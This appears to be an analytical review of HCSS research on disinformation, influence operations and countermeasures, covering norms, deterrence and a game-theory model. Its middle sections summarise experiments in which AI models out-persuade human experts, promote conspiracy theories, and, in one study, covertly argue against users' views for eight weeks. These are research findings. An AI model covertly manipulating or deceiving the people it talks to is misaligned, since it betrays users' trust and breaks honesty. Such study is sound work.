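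The authors choose a before-and-after comparison because there is no time for a better method. It would show whether the division moved, which the commander most needs to know, but not whether the deception caused the move, since the enemy might have preferred bridge A anyway. The authors acknowledge that this method usually gives only rough estimates.

HCSS expects AI to help measure the effects of influence operations. Software could track whether a message reached its intended audience, or compare the feelings people express online before and after a campaign. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have built a system that detects accounts spreading disinformation and estimates their impact on a network. HCSS suggests that an army could adapt this system to assess its own operations.

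Sentiment analysis falls short of the paper's own standard, because an angry post does not show that anyone deserted or voted. Because language models can imitate human answers, the authors also suggest using them to create a hypothetical comparison group. This proposal has a more serious weakness, since a model cannot observe what real soldiers would have done without a leaflet. It can only produce a plausible guess, which may be least reliable for a closed enemy unit about which little public text exists. Such simulations could help planners choose between messages before a real test, but they cannot replace the test.

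The authors call the impact of these technologies "speculative" and leave the constraints and risks of using them out of that chapter. They finished the research in July 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the paper is an early assessment.

### AI against expert persuaders

More recent experiments test whether AI can make influence more effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four studies of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

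| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, received about eight hours' pay to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

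The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for a conspiracy. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracies. But a state willing to lie could choose a different model and would have no reason to ask for accuracy. The conversations promoting conspiracies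 had little effect, however, on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, so persuading one person may not lead to wider sharing.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence over the comparison group, while the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

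Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original conversation.

The clearest implication for covert campaigns is that a state that once needed skilled writers with a good command of the local language could instead have a model argue with many people at once under false names. But the experiment's participants had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a covert campaign must first get strangers to talk to its fake accounts. The experiment also provides little evidence about operations like Doppelganger, whose audience read articles and had no conversation with anyone.

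### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

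Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

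The result is discouraging for a state that hopes to insert propaganda into everyday chatbot conversations. The state would need control over a popular chatbot, and people may seldom raise the subject it cares about. But a 1-point shift can decide a close vote, and the test covered only one economic policy. Views on an unfamiliar foreign conflict might be easier to change.

Some covert state campaigns differ from the hidden condition, though. A Russian operator posing as a Dutch voter hides his identity but may argue openly. That is closer to the conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where participants did not know whether a human or a machine was trying to persuade them. Such an operator could have a large effect on anyone who keeps replying, but it is difficult to find enough people who will.

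Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the field as in studies, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Both can be right, because using AI this way doesn't mean it works. HCSS's work on measurement suggests that small effects would be hard to detect, so the lack of visible effects is weak evidence against them. It is better evidence against the idea that AI has already given states a reliable way to change public opinion.

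Together, the experiments support HCSS's concern about content more than its claims about targeting or reach. AI can make good arguments easier to produce, but a campaign still has to get people's attention, and may have to do so repeatedly as the arguments' effects fade.

### RuBase

HCSS also uses language models to study what others write. In RuBase, its project on Russia and Eurasia, it used them to analyse more than 250,000 Russian-language sources. Willemsen lists multilingual language processing and experiments with generative AI among the methods HCSS added or expanded in 2025. Such analysis can help researchers find recurring themes in more text than a small team could read, if people check a sample of the model's classifications.

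## Which countermeasures did HCSS recommend, and how well are they supported?

HCSS has recommended international norms, threats of retaliation, a more resilient society and closer cooperation between governments. It supports these with case studies, comparisons of national policies and a simulation. None of this research measured whether a countermeasure made a disinformation campaign less effective.

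### How a norm takes hold

*From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020) examines whether Western responses to five kinds of hostile activity created or strengthened norms. The five were Russian cyber operations against elections, Russian disinformation, ISIS propaganda, Chinese economic espionage and Chinese claims in the South China Sea. Norms are voluntary, but states can agree on them faster than on a treaty and can use them to shame a state that breaks them.

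The study uses a three-stage model by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink:

- **Emergence.** A practice can become normal simply because states repeat it and nobody objects. A state can also promote a new rule deliberately, usually by linking it to one that others already accept.
- **Cascade.** Once enough states accept the rule, others join to fit in or to avoid stigma.
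- **Internalisation.** States take the rule for granted, and it begins to shape what they see as their interests.

A state can promote a norm through persuasion, peer pressure or coercion. Even a government that accepts the norm for tactical reasons may go on complying out of habit.

American efforts against Chinese commercial espionage show how this can work and how it can fail. The United States first tried to work through the United Nations, but China refused. Washington then issued indictments and threatened sanctions, and Presidents Obama and Xi reached a bilateral agreement. The later tariff war gave China less reason to keep to it.

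A countermeasure can strengthen a norm by challenging a hostile act before it becomes accepted practice, but it can also set a precedent for other states to copy. Faesen and colleagues call these precedents "second-order normative effects" and warn that they can damage the long-term interests of the state that set them. For example, a government that hacks a foreign broadcaster it accuses of lying may stop the broadcasts for a week, but it also gives other governments an argument for hacking broadcasters they dislike.

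### American and French responses to Russia

Operators at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory", posed as American activists on social media. The agency was part of a wider Russian effort with a budget of $35 million between January 2016 and June 2018, according to the US Department of Justice. The American government did little in response during the 2016 election. In November 2018, around the midterm elections, US Cyber Command hacked the agency and shut it down for several days. As a threat, the United States also let it be known that it had placed malware in Russia's power grid.

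France faced a hack-and-leak operation during its 2017 presidential election. Emmanuel Macron's campaign expected to be hacked, so it planted forged documents for the attackers to steal, including an email copied to a fictional CIA agent from a French spy comedy. The forgeries slowed the attackers down and made the leak easier to discredit. When the documents appeared, the campaign alerted the media regulator, which asked major news outlets not to spread them. The electoral commission issued a similar warning the next day. Most traditional media held back from spreading the documents or urged caution. The campaign also barred the Russian outlet RT from its events.

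Faesen and colleagues judge the French response a success because the leak attracted little attention compared with the Russian campaign in the United States. This comparison is weak evidence that French methods are better, because the French had to contain one leak shortly before a vote, while the Americans faced fake accounts that had been posting for years. Forged emails, for example, can confuse someone who steals documents but do nothing to counter invented stories posted online.

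The study is more useful on the precedents that countermeasures set. By hacking the troll factory, the United States implied that a state may attack whatever it considers fake news. Russia and China already treat hostile information as a weapon, and could use the same reasoning against Western media or charities. By threatening the power grid, the United States also implied that states may hold each other's critical infrastructure hostage. Macron's treatment of RT set a precedent that other politicians could use to call legitimate journalists propagandists. The authors consider this less serious than the American precedents.

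These are predictions about how other states will behave, and the study does not show that any state changed its behaviour because of the American operations. The criticism of the United States also relies heavily on an earlier article by Alexander Klimburg, who co-wrote the full HCSS report.

Across the five cases, Faesen and colleagues find that coercive measures carry greater risks of this kind than milder ones, especially when a state uses them openly in peacetime. That is plausible, but the French case study leaves out the second-order effects that resilience measures can have. For example, a campaign that forges its own emails gives voters a reason to doubt any leaked document, including real evidence of wrongdoing.

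### A ban on covert election interference

International law does not explicitly prohibit disinformation. The principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, but disinformation may not count as coercion because readers are free to reject a false story. Faesen and colleagues therefore propose a narrower norm against covert interference in elections, where the argument that interference is coercive is strongest.

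Open influence would remain acceptable. RT and the BBC could broadcast abroad, and governments could fund foreign civil society groups if they declared the money. Secret funding, hacking and disguised messaging would be off-limits. Under the proposal, the United States would begin by banning such interference by its own intelligence agencies, then win over its allies and open talks with Russia.

This rule is attractive because governments would only have to establish who was behind a message and whether that party had hidden its role, without deciding whether the message was true. Establishing this is still difficult when a campaign works through local allies.

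It is also unclear why Russia would accept the norm. It would restrict methods Russia uses while protecting Western support for civil society, which Moscow sees as interference. HCSS hopes that a Western promise to abstain would let the Kremlin present the deal as a victory. The EU has since banned Russian state media, whose open propaganda the norm would have tolerated.

The case on ISIS propaganda led to a different proposal, that truthfulness should be the standard for wartime information operations. HCSS gave the Dutch army similar advice two years later.

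Faesen and colleagues acknowledge that their five cases are too few and too different to show which strategies work best. Two involved emerging norms, two produced only proposals, and the fifth, in the South China Sea, involved a challenge to an established norm. They still conclude that norms are relevant tools for shaping hostile behaviour. The cases support thinking about precedents before acting, but they provide much less evidence on whether a new norm would restrain Russia.

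### The turn to punishment

A state can deter an attacker by convincing it that an attack will fail (denial) or by threatening to retaliate (punishment). The Multinational Capability Development Campaign, a military research programme, made the case for punishment in *Deterrence by Punishment* (2019), which came before HCSS's norms study. The paper uses Russian election interference to argue that resilience is necessary but not enough to change Russia's behaviour.

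*Ten Guidelines for Dealing with Hybrid Threats* (Bertolini, Minicozzi and Sweijs, 2023) addresses the same problem for small and middle powers such as the Netherlands. Western governments had already become better at spotting hybrid threats and limiting the damage. The paper concentrates on active measures associated with punishment, and explains how to build good practice in cross-domain deterrence into policy. In cross-domain deterrence, the response need not resemble the attack. A government could, for example, answer a disinformation campaign with sanctions or expulsions.

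Sweijs worked on both the 2020 study and the guidelines, and the two are compatible if a state chooses its punishment carefully. The earlier study found that indictments and diplomatic sanctions set less dangerous precedents than open hacking. But it also described coercion mostly as a tool for strong states, which can identify the culprit and have the political will to act. A small country may have neither the evidence nor the economic weight to make a threat believable.

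Acting through the EU helps with the second problem. Jasper notes that in December 2024 the EU imposed its first sanctions explicitly linked to information manipulation, in connection with Russia. This doesn't show that the sanctions deterred anyone. When a government sees no campaign, it may not know whether its opponent held back or went undetected.

### A game between attacker and defender

In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) tried to use a mathematical model to compare countermeasures. Their scenario is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as power grids and ports, so the results do not apply directly to disinformation.

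The defender moves first and either does nothing or chooses one of five measures: sharing intelligence with allies, improving cyber resilience across society, attacking the opponent's networks, keeping the opponent's suppliers out of the market, or openly threatening a response. The attacker then attacks or holds back. The defender loses the cost of the measure plus any damage, and the attacker gains the value of that damage minus the cost of the attack.

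In the first version of the model, the attacker does not calculate. Each measure simply leaves some probability of an attack, so the defender wants to minimise:

expected loss = cost of the measure + probability of attack × expected damage if attacked

Vonk and colleagues took their estimates from the literature and from seven analysts, some of them junior, who could adjust the figures once. Because the estimates were so uncertain, the researchers gave each one a range and drew 1,000 sets of values.

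The table shows the calculation for four of the measures, using the averages of those ranges. Amounts are in millions of US dollars, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's inputs and rounded.

| Measure | Cost | Probability of attack | Damage if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 150 | 50% | 200 | 250 |
| Societal cyber resilience | 300 | 33% | 220 | 370 |
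| Offensive cyber operations | 250 | 45% | 370 | 420 |
| Market restrictions | 400 | 20% | 120 | 420 |

A 50 per cent chance of losing $200 million adds an expected $100 million to the $150 million cost of intelligence sharing. Market restrictions prevent more attacks and damage, but they cost far more than they save.

Vonk and colleagues instead find that market restrictions most often rank first, despite their cost. Random variation seems too small to explain the discrepancy. It is unclear whether some percentages in the appendix are chances of an attack or of successful deterrence, but the second reading would make market restrictions look even worse. The paper's optimisation formula also adds the cost of a measure where it should subtract it, though this may be only a slip in notation. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the top ranking of market restrictions is not a good basis for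 policy.

The paper's explanation of the results for punishment measures is easier to accept. Offensive operations and open threats rank among the best measures in some runs and among the worst in others, because they prevent the damage if they deter the attacker but do little or nothing to reduce it if they fail.

### When the attacker calculates too

In the second version, the attacker weighs the likely gain from attacking against the downsides. The defender knows this, so it predicts the attacker's best reply to each measure and picks the measure with the best result for itself. Game theorists call the outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which neither side relies on a threat it would not want to carry out.

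Suppose an attack costs the attacker $250 million. Intelligence sharing would limit the damage to about $200 million, which would deter the attacker at a cost to the defender of only $150 million. Market restrictions would also prevent the attack, but would cost $400 million.

If the attack costs only $150 million, intelligence sharing no longer prevents it. The defender spends $150 million on sharing and suffers $200 million in damage, for a total loss of $350 million. Market restrictions would still stop the attack but cost $400 million, so the defender does better by sharing intelligence and absorbing the attack.

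Vonk and colleagues get a similar pattern from their 1,000 runs:

| Defender's choice | No attack | Attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 697 | 15 | 712 |
| Market restrictions | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Societal cyber resilience | 98 | 1 | 99 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 76 | 3 | 79 |
| Open threats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for open threats results from the model's design and is not evidence about whether deterrence by punishment works. The attacker's payoff includes the cost of the attack but not any later retaliation. An open threat does not reduce damage either, so in this version it cannot change the attacker's decision.

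The model also assumes that the defender knows exactly how the attacker weighs costs and gains, which real governments rarely do. It covers one attack and one response, although hybrid campaigns usually continue for years. It also treats the attacker's gain as equal to the defender's loss in dollars. That is especially hard to apply to disinformation, because nobody has a good price for a loss of trust in elections, and Moscow may value it quite differently from the government it targets.

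In the sensitivity analysis, the probability that the opponent would attack anyway was the most influential input for every option except cyber resilience. Better intelligence about how a particular opponent reacts could therefore be more useful than a more precise estimate of a measure's cost. The paper presents the model as a prototype and calls for a more rigorous way of collecting expert estimates and for scenarios beyond cyberattacks.

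### Resilience and its limits

Resilience, which includes public awareness, education and secure systems, is the least controversial of HCSS's recommendations. It doesn't require proof of who was responsible for an operation, and it also helps against domestic falsehoods.

Among HCSS's own researchers, Gerben Bakker and Yarin Eski object that a resilient society alone will not suffice. Jasper likewise writes that the Netherlands and the EU could benefit from better understanding what to do when resilience measures fall short, and wants them to plan responses in advance.

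The game's logic supports this objection. Resilience deters an attacker only if it pushes the expected gain below the cost of trying. A large cyberattack may be expensive, but running fake accounts is cheap, and generative AI can make it cheaper. Resilience would therefore have to remove nearly all the benefit of such a campaign to deter it. It is still worth investing in because it can limit the harm.

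Measuring resilience is difficult too. HCSS runs the Public Monitor on Societal Stability, a survey for the Dutch police. A survey like this can provide a baseline for public attitudes before a crisis if it repeats the same questions, though any later change in attitudes may have causes other than the crisis.

Fieldwork in Moldova suggests that resilience also depends on problems that have little to do with information. *The Last Mile of Russian Interference*, published by the French military research institute IRSEM, draws on interviews and observation in the southern region of Gagauzia in summer 2025. Although the authorities had officially closed the information space to Russian narratives, these still reached people through channels such as laundered media content and secret equipment for receiving Russian television. The narratives succeeded partly because people felt politically, socially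 and ethnically marginalised. Fact-checking does little about such grievances, and banning Russian channels may deepen them. IRSEM calls for a response that goes beyond security measures.

### Cooperation with the Indo-Pacific

In *Building Bridges*, Jasper makes three recommendations to governments in Europe and the Indo-Pacific:

- **Agree on common terms**, so that they can share early warnings and analysis, and jointly name those responsible.
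- **Make better use of existing dialogues**, with regular meetings on both strategy and operations, before creating new bodies.
- **Bring in technology companies**, to work towards common standards, more data for researchers and more openness about content moderation.

Further cooperation could build on many existing channels. The EU discusses disinformation with Japan, South Korea and India, NATO shares experience with four Indo-Pacific partners, and Australia and New Zealand observe the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism. Jasper finds that much of this work is still at an early stage, with few joint programmes.

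The practical case for common terms is strong. If one government counts any foreign propaganda and another counts only covert activity, their incident figures cannot be compared. The EU itself has no single legal definition of disinformation. Data protection rules also differ, so agreeing on terms would not be enough to let governments share everything they know.

Political differences are harder to overcome. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods imposes heavy fines for false statements of fact, and Cambodia has closed opposition outlets it accused of spreading foreign-backed narratives. Jasper says some governments in the region use the threat to suppress dissent. If European states agreed on a loose definition with these governments, they could lend legitimacy to censorship.

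Australia's approach is a better starting point. It separates interference from ordinary influence by whether the behaviour is covert, coercive or corrupting. Like the 2020 norm proposal, this test concerns conduct, not opinion. The Australian embassy helped fund this brief too, and the brief presents Australia as a prominent example, but the distinction is still useful.

Romanian authorities annulled the country's 2024 presidential election over fears of foreign interference and held it again, which shows how much can depend on such judgements. Such a decision may protect an election or damage trust in it, depending largely on whether the public accepts the evidence. On 26 November, Veltman (2026) announced an HCSS and Clingendael conference on this dilemma in Moldova, Armenia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina in *Election interference and Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)*.

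### Have governments used the advice?

HCSS has presented its work to officials and military researchers who might use it. According to HCSS, Louk Faesen briefed the EU Council's working party on hybrid threats about the norms study. Maarten Vonk presented a related model at a military communications conference linked to NATO's Science and Technology Organization, according to HCSS's *ICMCIS presentation by Maarten Vonk*. Neither of HCSS's notices mentions a decision that followed.

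The Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence funded the norms study, the guidelines and the model through PROGRESS, so officials probably received the reports. But all three carry disclaimers saying that they do not represent the government's view.

A government policy that resembles an HCSS recommendation does not prove that HCSS influenced it either. The Netherlands invoked the principle of non-intervention against Covid-19 disinformation in April 2020, five months before HCSS published its proposal to build a norm on that principle. In that case, HCSS was drawing on a position the Dutch government already held.
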